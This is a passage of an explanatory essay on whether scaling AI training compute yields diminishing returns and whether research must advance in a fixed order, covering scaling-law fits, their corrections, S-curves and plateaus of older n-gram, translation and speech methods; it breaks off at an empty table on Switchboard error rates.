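# Diminishing returns from scaling AI methods, and whether research can skip steps

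## What the two questions ask

Forecasters who estimate when AI systems will gain particular abilities disagree on two questions about research. The first is whether adding more of the same ingredients to a working method, above all computing power, improves results less and less, and whether the improvement can stop altogether. The second is whether researchers must make certain intermediate advances in a certain order or can skip some of them. The answers affect each other because once one method stops producing improvements, the field advances only as fast as researchers can reach another.

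### How a language model learns

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that loosely resemble brain cells. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, without anyone writing in the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers may learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine these into faces.

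For a language model, the examples are text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero, so a lower loss is better. Researchers measure the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising.

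OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an article by the company's chief scientist, puts the loss on the company's main test set at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for its successor, GPT-4. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 40%. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero. OpenAI does not know how large the irreducible loss, the part no model could remove, is for its own data.

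Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic operations, used to train a model. It grows with the size of the network and the number of training tokens. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict tokens across a large body of text. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are rewarded or penalised and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The rewards may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

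"More compute" can therefore mean a bigger pre-training run, more reinforcement learning, or more computation at the time of use, as when a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models, more data and more compute in pre-training. The loss doesn't measure much of this recent improvement. OpenAI concedes that writing out reasoning steps drastically improves ability without lowering the loss. Anyone who claims that scaling has stopped working therefore needs to specify which input and which output they mean.

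### Does more of the same buy less?

A research direction is a family of methods that share one core technique. Researchers improve the technique by tuning and enlarging it. Examples include pre-training on next-token prediction and the hand-written rules of earlier AI. A direction shows diminishing returns when each added unit of an input yields less than the one before.

The arithmetic is easy to follow in an older forecast from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The input is the computing budget, and the output is the share of AI-written programs that pass. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

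| Computing budget | Pass rate | Points gained | Cost of each extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% | | |
| $100 million | about 75% | 10 | $9 million |
| $1 billion | about 80% | 5 | $180 million |
| $1 trillion | about 90% | 10 | about $100 billion |

Returns per dollar fall steeply, but the decline looks much gentler when measured by the failures that remain. Failures drop from 35% to 25%, then to 20%, then to 10%, and from $100 million upwards each tenfold increase in the budget removes about a fifth of the remaining failures. The figures are round, so this pattern is weak evidence, but it does explain how one person can see progress stalling and another can see steady progress in the same numbers. The forecast also assumed a constant method, but record pass rates already exceeded these figures when CSET wrote, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing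 models.

A direction is exhausted when more compute, data and tuning no longer bring useful gains. Returns can diminish for a very long time without reaching that point. It is hard to judge which gains are useful because, as CSET points out, a small improvement may be enough to give a model a valuable or risky ability. The expected pattern of returns also differs between stages of training. Researchers usually fit pre-training with a power law, under which gains shrink but continue, whereas *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits reinforcement learning with a curve that levels off at a ceiling.

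In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that, because of diminishing returns, even a company able to enlarge its models exponentially faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage in capability, and developers with small budgets will approach the leaders. Their model assumes a fixed distribution of data and a next-token objective, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, the source of many recent gains.

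They also assume that differences in loss fairly reflect differences in ability, which OpenAI's chief scientist disputes. He expects that as models near the irreducible loss, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. His main example is a model with a loss of about 0.76 that began to settle open problems in mathematics. This is one company's account of its own model, and he grants that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. But if he is right, a flattening loss curve would be poor evidence that a method is exhausted.

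### Must the steps come in order?

Suppose four developments, A, B, C and D, came one after another. Their order was fixed if each was a prerequisite for the next, meaning that nobody could have made, recognised or used the later one without the earlier one. Historians of technology have long argued over a strong version of this idea, in which the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill.

A partial order is looser because only some pairs of steps have a necessary sequence. If B and C both need A, and D needs both B and C, then researchers can go A, B, C, D or A, C, B, D. If D needs only one of the two, they can skip the other, and an observer who thought the historical route was the only one would call the result a leap. Under free jumps, there are hardly any such constraints. A good enough idea could have come decades earlier, and the historical order reflects little more than who happened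 to think of what, and when.

(Forecasters also use "leap" for a result that lands well above the prior trend. That is a matter of size, not order. A method can omit a step and still land exactly on the trend line.)

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, lists the landmarks that led to current AI systems: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots that learned from human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Part of this order is true by definition, since a transformer is a neural network and could not have come before them. But the dates alone cannot show whether laboratories had to build chatbots before reasoning models or just happened to, because there is only one history to examine.

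Some mechanisms would produce a real order. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg wrote of a "compulsive sequence", in which a breakthrough in one area creates a new technical problem in a related area. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) repeats his example of high-speed steel, which improved cutting tools and so prompted engineers to build sturdier machines to drive them. Even this order is less strict than it looks, because the steel gave engineers a reason to build the sturdier machines, which they might have been able to build earlier had they wanted them.

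OpenAI's chief scientist leans towards the looser end. He writes that deep learning has "a long history of simple insights being missed for years", and he thinks AI systems could find a great many such insights in pre-training as soon as 2027. If people missed a simple insight for years, its prerequisites were presumably in place throughout. But he gives no examples, and an insight can look simple only in hindsight.

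### Where the questions meet: the S-curve

When a research direction stops producing gains, the field's pace depends on how soon researchers can reach the next one, which depends on what has to exist first. The best-known model of this shift from one direction to the next is the technology S-curve, which Richard Foster proposed in 1986. A plot of a technology's performance against the effort put into it should rise slowly at first, then steepen, and then flatten.

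*Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) explains the reasoning behind Foster's S-curve. At first people are mostly learning and running into dead ends, so measured performance hardly improves. Then they exploit what they have learned, and each unit of effort produces more improvement. Eventually the technology nears its physical or architectural limits, and progress slows. Foster built on the work of the economist Giovanni Dosi, who in 1982 distinguished improvement along an existing "technological trajectory" from the rarer founding of a new one. A research direction is much the same as one of Dosi's trajectories.

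A field can keep progressing even if every research direction in it eventually slows, as long as a new one starts in time. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a companion post from Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with the airspeed record. Three or four generations of engine technology each improved, hit a limit and gave way to a better one. The record then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because the last generation had reached its limit and nobody had the economic or political will to develop a successor.

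The evidence that technologies follow S-curves is mixed. Sood and colleagues tested forecasting models on 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, batteries and printers, by predicting each technology's most recent five years from its earlier record. Their "step and wait" model, in which flat stretches alternate with sudden jumps of irregular size, predicted better than the traditional S-shaped Bass and Gompertz curves. Some of the flat stretches may appear because they recorded the best product on sale, which can stay the same while laboratory work advances. They also plotted performance against time, whereas Foster's curve plots it against effort. Their finding is evidence against using smooth S-curves for forecasting, but weaker evidence against the idea that progress in a given direction eventually runs out.

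Gans and colleagues raise a different doubt, that the shape may depend on people's choices as much as on the technology. A flat stretch may mean only that people have stopped exploring. Better Place and Tesla both bet on lithium-ion batteries for electric cars. Better Place accepted the batteries available at the time and built stations where drivers could swap them. Tesla started with an expensive sports car and kept working on the battery. Better Place went into liquidation in 2013, while the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018.

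Dating a slowdown is also difficult, because a curve can fit past data well and still put the bend in the wrong year. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, and concluded that exponential growth would need new breakthroughs to continue. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model did not fit the projection. The post compares this to United Nations birth-rate projections and solar power forecasts, which repeatedly predicted a levelling-off that did not arrive. These examples are hand-picked failures, so they cannot show how often such predictions are wrong, and one model does not prove that growth will never slow.

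### What a forecaster would conclude

If the current direction keeps producing gains, the central forecast extrapolates the trend whatever the answer to the second question, which mainly affects how much surprise to allow for. If the steps come in a fixed order, observers can list the remaining ones and watch for them. If the order is only partial, a missing milestone is weak evidence that later ones are far off, because researchers may be reaching them by another route. If research can jump freely to later steps, the trend is only a lower bound on progress, and an outsider with a better idea might overtake it at any time.

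If the direction is exhausted, the second question matters far more. If steps must come in a fixed order, progress depends on one particular step, and forecasters have to estimate when that step and its missing prerequisites will arrive. If several routes are open, the pause lasts only as long as the quickest route takes. If research can skip steps freely, progress requires only a new idea, but that could come next month or in thirty years, and forecasters have little to go on besides how often such ideas have come before. Until a successor appears, the convergence that Gundlach and colleagues predict becomes more plausible, since the leaders' larger budgets can no longer buy further progress.

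Astral Codex Ten estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that says a process about which little else is known will probably go on for about as long as it has already lasted. In the version that reproduces the blog's figures, a process that has lasted *a* years has an *x*/(*a* + *x*) chance of ending within the next *x* years. The trend of scaling up AI has run for about seven years, so the chance that it breaks within two more is 2/9, or 22%. By the same formula, the median wait for an advance as large as transformers, which are nine years old, is nine years, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the median wait is sixteen years, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within about five.

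This argument responds to the claim that human-level AI must be far off because language models cannot lead to it. Critics of language models disagree about how far back researchers must go to find an alternative. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yann LeCun thinks the successor may lie within deep learning, while Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. By the blog's estimate, even these critics should allow a 25% chance that the necessary shift will happen within three to five years.

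The inference introduced by "therefore" does look weak. The numbers are even weaker than they appear, because each rests on a single interval and on a judgement about which past advances were big enough to count. They are also estimates of when an advance as large as the transformer will arrive, and that advance might not be the one that was missing.

The post responds to the worry that a new method would need years of development. Five years separated the transformer from ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the computers now exist. This response holds if the new method runs well on the same computers. The post also suggests that if scaling stopped producing gains, the laboratories would spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and growth would resume from where it had stopped. That takes a side on the second question, because it assumes that at least one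 of those proposals already has everything it needs to work. A forecaster who thinks that some prerequisite is still missing should expect the pause to last until somebody supplies it.

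## How much each tenfold increase in compute buys

Researchers find that language models' loss falls in much the same way as the failure rates in the CSET forecast. Each tenfold increase in training compute removes roughly the same share of the remaining loss that a better model could eliminate. A short formula describes this pattern and can be used to calculate how quickly the returns fall. It doesn't measure how much a given reduction in loss is worth, which is a harder question.

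### The arithmetic of a power law

The usual formula is:

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, L(C) is the loss of the best model a laboratory can train with it, and L₀ is the irreducible loss. The other term is the reducible loss, which more compute can shrink. The constant a sets its size, and the scaling exponent b sets how fast it shrinks. Both are positive.

The derivative gives the effect of one extra operation:

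dL/dC = −a·b·C^(−b−1)

The minus sign means that more compute always lowers the loss. But the exponent on C is negative, so each extra operation lowers the loss by less as C grows, whatever the values of a and b. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the benefit of an extra operation by 10^(1+b), which is always more than ten.

To halve the reducible loss, a laboratory must multiply its compute by a factor k such that k^(−b) = 1/2, which gives k = 2^(1/b). This factor doesn't depend on the starting point, so a second halving requires the same multiple as the first, applied to a much larger amount of compute. If b is 0.05, k is 2^20, or about a million. If b is 0.15, k is about a hundred, which is ten thousand times smaller.

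### The Kaplan and Chinchilla fits

The first influential estimate came from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The team trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights) on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050 after correcting for inefficient training settings, and −0.057 without the correction. The formula had no irreducible term, so by the corrected fit a million times more compute halves the whole loss.

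Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curve bending, but they knew it eventually must, because text is partly unpredictable. They estimated where by finding the point at which two of their own laws conflicted. They recommended adding data so slowly as compute grew that their compute law eventually predicted a lower loss than their data law did for that amount of data. The two predictions crossed at a loss of about 1.7 and a budget of about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. They guessed that 1.7 might be roughly the irreducible loss of text, and described the crossing as many orders of magnitude away. Two years later DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which is close to that budget.

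Chinchilla came out of a study of more than 400 smaller training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to them:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E corresponds to L₀, and the other terms are the loss added by using a finite model and finite training data. The reported values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

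Training uses about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model must see less text. The best split is reached when moving compute between model size and text no longer helps, which happens when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. The two penalties then stay in fixed proportion as the budget grows, and both fall as compute raised to the power −b, where b = αβ/(α + β). With the unrounded constants, b is about 0.155.

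Those constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that rounding β to 0.28 had biased the predictions, and that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original team's lead authors confirmed. The published error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The published formula also implied that laboratories should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula gives about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla.

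| | 2020 fit | 2022 fit, as published | 2022 fit, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | none | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.076 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exponent for data | 0.095 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Exponent for compute | 0.050 | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Removed by ten times more compute | 11% of all loss | 30% of reducible loss | 34% of reducible loss |
| Compute needed to halve that loss | about 1,000,000 times | about 88 times | about 49 times |

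Returns improved much less between 2020 and 2022 than the bottom row suggests, because the million refers to the whole loss and the 49 only to the reducible part. Under the corrected formula, at around 10²⁰ operations, the whole loss falls as roughly the 0.05 power of compute, close to what Kaplan and colleagues measured. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different text. Pearce and Song (2024) made a more careful one in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They roughly recovered the 2020 exponent from the 2022 formula by using small models, changing how they counted parameters and leaving out the irreducible term.

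### Why the two teams gave different advice

The teams also disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training text. For ten times more compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about five times larger, trained on about twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a little over three times, which produced better models for the same compute. The best model size grew as C^0.73 in the first study and C^0.50 in the second, where C is compute.

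Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the weight adjustments are at each stage of training. The earlier team had used the same long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the adjustments had become small, with a higher loss than they could have reached.

Pearce and Song instead traced most of the gap to how the two studies counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small network. When Pearce and Song applied the 2022 formula without those parameters, over the earlier study's range of model sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

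Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs and corrected the 2020 set-up in stages. On one dataset the exponent started at about 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the computation in the network's last layer, and to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the adjustments grow. Matching the schedule to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the other training settings for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with a schedule that never shrank the adjustments. So the original explanation was mostly wrong, and the bookkeeping accounts for a good part of the gap but probably not all of it. (The order in which they made the changes affects how much credit each one gets.)

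They also found that better warm-up and tuning lowered the loss a lot in small models but only slightly in large ones. This side result matters more to forecasters because poorly tuned small runs make the curve look steeper than it is, so extrapolating from them overestimates the gains from scale.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

With the corrected constants, the formula gives these returns for a laboratory that always splits its budget in the best way:

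| Training compute (operations) | Total loss | Reducible loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Gain per added 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 0.488 | | |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.324 | 0.164 | 0.018 |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 0.215 | 0.109 | 0.0012 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.143 | 0.072 | 0.00008 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.000005 |

"Diminishing returns" can refer to at least three measures of gain. The gain per added operation, in the last column, falls about fifteenfold from each row to the next. The gain per tenfold increase in compute shrinks by only about a third each time. As a share of the reducible loss, the gain per tenfold increase stays constant at 34%.

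Or they may mean that a new model has done worse than the fitted law predicted. If a laboratory used 10²⁴ operations efficiently and got a loss of 2.00 instead of the predicted 1.96, the gap would need an explanation, whereas the other two kinds of decline follow from the formula.

A shortfall is hard to establish because the prediction itself may be wrong. None of the runs behind the 2022 fit reached 10²³ operations, so the last three rows of the table are extrapolations. A formula can also fit past runs closely and still predict badly. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in a large grid of runs. Yet when extrapolating to other model sizes, its error was about three times that of a rival formula in which model size and data interact. *Skaling* proposes the rival formula, so the comparison needs independent checking.

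Part of the trouble is the choice of training runs. If every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, model size and data always rise together, and fitting can't separate their effects on the loss. Quite different constants then fit past runs equally well but give different forecasts. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) works through the algebra and reports that in 183 of 900 fits of the 2020 formula, two of the four constants stayed almost exactly at their starting values. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, survey the wider literature and warn that the equation, the training set-up and the fitting method can each change the fitted law and the conclusions people draw from it. A small gap between a new model and an old curve is therefore poor evidence that scaling has broken down.

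### Ord's scaling paradox and Gwern's objection

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, January 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the returns to scale are extremely poor and that the 2020 charts make this hard to see. Both axes are logarithmic, and the plots are stretched to run from corner to corner, so any power law looks like steady progress. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. By the 2020 fit, doubling accuracy takes a million times more compute, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow anywhere near that fast.

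Ord adds that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but each further improvement still requires the same multiple of compute. A method that raised the exponent itself would lower that multiple. Ord doesn't conclude that laboratories were wrong to scale up, because they had room to multiply their spending by thousands, and a system that could do much of the world's work might justify the expense even with very poor returns on compute.

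The figure of 20 depends heavily on how he measures accuracy. He uses one divided by the total loss, which counts the unpredictability of text as the model's inaccuracy. If accuracy is instead one divided by the *reducible* loss, the corrected 2022 constants give a power of between five and six. That is still steep, so a milder form of his conclusion holds. He also takes the bend in the 2022 loss curve on a logarithmic chart as a sign of even worse scaling, but any curve with an irreducible term bends that way, whatever its exponent.

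The pseudonymous writer Gwern had made the opposing case two months before Ord's essay, in comments on *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, a post by the economist Scott Sumner on Econlib. Sumner compares a language model to someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks, and argues that a hundred more would not make that person ten times as knowledgeable, and probably not even twice. Gwern agreed that returns diminish but replied that they had done so "right from the start", and that engineers had used the power laws to plan the models. In Gwern's view, reports of disappointing new models mattered only if they showed a worse decline than everyone had already predicted. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a note on Gwern's website, gives the same definition.

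This also explains why *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's essay on GPT-3, says that the model's huge increase in size "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". The statement makes sense if "diminishing" returns are those that fall below the expected curve, but taken literally it contradicts the later comments.

Ord and Gwern largely accept the same curve. Gwern is right that a forecaster who already extrapolates a power law learns nothing from hearing that the latest tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by less than the one before. Ord's point concerns how long the extrapolation can last. If compute doubles twice a year and the exponent is 0.178, the reducible loss halves about every 2.8 years for as long as the doubling continues. When the money or electricity for the next doubling runs out, progress from scale slows abruptly, so a research direction can be exhausted in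 practice even though its scaling law still holds.

Gwern also lists several reasons a new model might disappoint, only one of which is a poor fit to the scaling law. The training run may have failed. The model may predict text less well than the law implied. The laboratory may have used only ten times the compute of the previous model, when earlier generations had used about a hundred times. Under the corrected fit, a tenfold increase would remove 34% of the reducible loss, compared with 56% for a hundredfold increase. Or the model may predict text as well as expected while its benchmark scores stall or its users notice no difference.

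### When loss and usefulness part ways

The loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. For example, the decisive steps in mathematical proofs are a tiny fraction of all writing, so a model could become much better at them while its average loss barely changed. It could also lower its average loss by learning things nobody needs.

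On long tasks, a small drop in the error rate per step can greatly increase the chance of success. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and the errors are independent. A model that gets 4% of steps wrong will finish the task about 2% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 13%, and halving it again raises it to 37%. The second halving adds more than the first, though the gains shrink again once success is nearly certain. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions Ord's later claims about the compute used to run a model on the grounds that similar thresholds might exist there. A $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, in which case logarithmic returns could be well worth paying for. Its author isn't sure whether such thresholds exist.

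Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that the raw loss could mislead. If a string of random tokens were added to each text, no model could predict it, so the loss would rise by a fixed amount even though no model had become less able. They suggested that the informative number would be the distance from this noise floor, and that even a small decrease in that distance might mean a significant improvement in quality.

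OpenAI's chief scientist similarly expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as loss nears its floor. This could be true even if progress per tenfold increase in compute has not sped up. In the table above, going from 10²² to 10²³ operations lowers the loss by 0.109, and going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ lowers it by 0.048. If both steps improved a model's abilities equally, the later one would deliver more than twice as much improvement per unit of loss. The claim could also mean that each tenfold increase in compute improves abilities more than the last, but that would need separate evidence.

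*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* cites experiments in other settings in which generative models adapted for classification kept improving as their loss approached the floor. This is evidence against the idea that abilities stop improving when the loss does, but it doesn't show that the improvements get larger.

To test properly whether each tenfold increase in compute adds more than the one before, researchers would use a series of models trained by the same method and given the same post-training, each with ten times the compute of the last. They would choose the tasks in advance and include some that every existing model fails. They would also need a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, because percentage scores flatten near 100% whatever the model's ability.

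They would also need to know where the floor is. The published and corrected versions of the 2022 fit differ on this by 0.12, which is more than all the reducible loss left at 10²⁵ operations in the table. OpenAI's figures don't help outsiders much, because the company measures loss on its own internal code, and that isn't comparable with loss on web text. Its chief scientist expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be, so almost any impressive result at that level could seem to confirm the prediction. The prediction could be proved wrong if OpenAI named tasks its current models fail and said which ones it expected a model at 0.70 to manage.

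## Methods that stopped improving with more data and compute

Language models are still improving, so their scaling curves can't show whether a research direction eventually stops producing gains. Older methods are better test cases because researchers worked on them intensively for years and then moved to something else. Before neural networks became standard, language modelling relied on counting word sequences, machine translation on joining stored phrase translations, speech recognition on statistical models of short slices of sound, and image recognition on features that engineers designed by hand. Progress slowed with all four methods, though most could still be usefully improved.

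### Counting word sequences

An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it. A trigram model estimates the chance that "tea" follows "cup of" by dividing the number of times "cup of tea" appears in its training text by the number of times "cup of" appears. Training takes little more than a pass through the text, and more text makes these estimates more accurate.

The counts are always sparse, however, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁵ different trigrams and 10²⁵ different five-word sequences, far more than any collection of text could contain. Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, reports that a third of the trigrams in new newspaper articles had not appeared in 38 million words of other articles from the same source. Engineers filled the gaps by falling back on shorter sequences, a technique called smoothing. But a plain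 n-gram model can't use its count for "cup of tea" to estimate how likely "mug of tea" is, because it treats words as unrelated symbols. Longer sequences capture more context but make the counts sparser. Rosenfeld (1996) had already complained that n-gram models ignored everything outside their short window, but admitted that they were surprisingly difficult to improve on.

By 2000, Rosenfeld thought the gains from more text were levelling off. He cited an informal IBM estimate that two-word models effectively stop improving within several hundred million words, and three-word models within a few billion. Several fields already had that much text.

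A year later, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) showed that accuracy can seem to level off when more data would still improve it. The two Microsoft researchers trained simple classifiers to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than", from the words nearby. These were not language models, but they too depended on local word patterns. Earlier work on the task had used less than a million words of training text, and on a chart with a linear axis, accuracy seemed to level off at about that size. When Banko and Brill trained on up to a billion words and plotted the amount of text on a logarithmic axis, accuracy rose in nearly a straight line over the whole range.

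For "then" and "than", the error rate fell from 3.8% at a million words to 1.2% at a billion. For "among" and "between", it fell from 18.2% to 9.8%. Each tenfold increase in text removed about 31% of the errors for the first pair and 19% for the second, which is the same kind of pattern as a scaling law.

A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, examined a sample of the errors that one program still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained an informative word that had never appeared in training, so more text might have helped. In another 42%, the nearby words did not settle the answer, so more text would not have helped, but a better method could have corrected many of these errors by using the rest of the sentence or its meaning. The remaining 1% were mistakes in the test text. A method that ignores available information can therefore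 have its own error floor, well above the irreducible loss.

More data did not always make sparse counts reliable either. Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that the estimated frequencies of some single words had not stabilized after a billion words of text.

Google made the largest attempt to scale n-gram models. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues trained on up to two trillion tokens and stored as many as 300 billion n-grams. They also replaced the best smoothing method with a much cruder one, Stupid Backoff, and found that its quality approached that of the better method as the training text grew. Smoothing compensates for missing data, so the choice of method matters less when there is more text.

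Williams, Prasad and colleagues (2015), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, estimated how much n-gram models would improve with more data. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 73 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 73 equally likely words. They trained 5-gram models on up to eight billion words and extrapolated that beyond a trillion words, roughly the size of the largest collections at the time, each further tenfold increase in data would lower perplexity by less than 6%. By Rosenfeld's rule of thumb, a 5% reduction usually makes no practical difference.

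The fitted curve levelled off at a perplexity of about 73. On the same test, a recurrent neural network, which reads words one at a time and carries a summary of what came before, had already reached 57.5 after training on a billion words. Williams and colleagues allowed for a further 15% reduction from choosing the n-gram model's training text more carefully, which would lower its limit to about 62, still above the network's score. The limit is extrapolated across more than two orders of magnitude and based on one set of recorded talks, so the exact figure is unreliable. But even when both models were trained on the same data, the network's perplexity was 48% lower, and it used about half as many parameters.

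The network also improved with more compute. On another benchmark, Williams and colleagues doubled the number of units five times, from 128 to 4,096, and combined each network with an n-gram model. Each doubling reduced perplexity by between 6% and 8%, from 60.8 to 42.4 overall, while training time rose from six hours to two weeks. An n-gram model has no comparable setting, and with the text then available, lengthening its sequences beyond five words brought almost no improvement.

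Even so, n-grams remained useful. *Infini-gram* (2024) removed the limit on sequence length, indexed five trillion tokens and combined the counts with neural models of up to 70 billion parameters. The combination predicted text significantly better than the neural models alone. The counts had become an add-on to another method, as often happens when a research direction stops leading its field.

### Translation by phrases

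Phrase-based translation systems learned from texts paired with human translations. They found short word sequences that regularly corresponded, such as "guten Morgen" and "good morning", and stored them in a table with probabilities. To translate a sentence, the system split it into phrases from the table, translated and reordered them, and used an n-gram model to score how closely each possible result resembled natural language.

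That last component needs text in only one language, which is plentiful, so it was the easiest part to enlarge. Enlarging it continued to improve translations, but the gains became small for the effort. In 2014, a team built a model of five-word sequences from 975 billion tokens of web text. It raised scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. Williams and colleagues improved an English–Russian system by 1.1 points by using a neural network to re-rank its candidate translations.

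The phrase table's counts were sparse, like those of an n-gram model, and the problem was worse because translated text is scarcer than text in a single language. A bigger table also did little to help with long-distance changes in word order. The system translated each phrase largely without regard to distant words, so it struggled when a German verb at the end of a long clause had to move to the middle of an English one.

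The phrase-based translation systems that the University of Edinburgh entered in an annual competition improved little from 2013 to 2016. On a fixed English–German test, they scored 20.3 in 2013, 20.9 in 2014, 20.8 in 2015 and 21.5 in 2016. A neural system from Montreal scored 18.9 in 2015, below Edinburgh's phrase-based system, but Edinburgh's own neural system scored 24.7 the next year.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system on increasing amounts of English–Spanish text:

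| Share of the training text | Phrase-based (BLEU) | Neural (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1024 | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 1/16 | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| All (about 386 million words) | 28.4 | 31.1 |

Over the last four doublings of the training text, the phrase-based system gained about 0.9 points per doubling and the neural system about 1.4. Adding a very large n-gram model raised the phrase-based system's score to 30.4, which was still below the neural system's. Phrase-based translation was therefore still improving with more text when the field abandoned it, but neural translation had already overtaken it and was improving faster with the same text.

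### Speech recognition on Switchboard

Before about 2011, nearly all speech recognisers combined two statistical models. A hidden Markov model represented speech as a sequence of unseen states, each corresponding to part of a speech sound. A Gaussian mixture model (a weighted sum of bell curves) gave the probability that each state would produce the acoustic measurements in a slice of sound about a hundredth of a second long. The recogniser then searched for the word sequence that best explained all the slices.

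Two assumptions limited what the hidden Markov model could learn. It treated neighbouring slices of audio as independent once the state was known, which is false because a speaker's accent and the noise on the line persist from one slice to the next. Each state also had its own bell curves, so the model learned little about one sound from examples of another. Engineers could add more curves, but each had to be fitted to its own share of the data.

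Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers, was the standard test. These word error rates are for the Switchboard calls in a test set from the year 2000:

| Year | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
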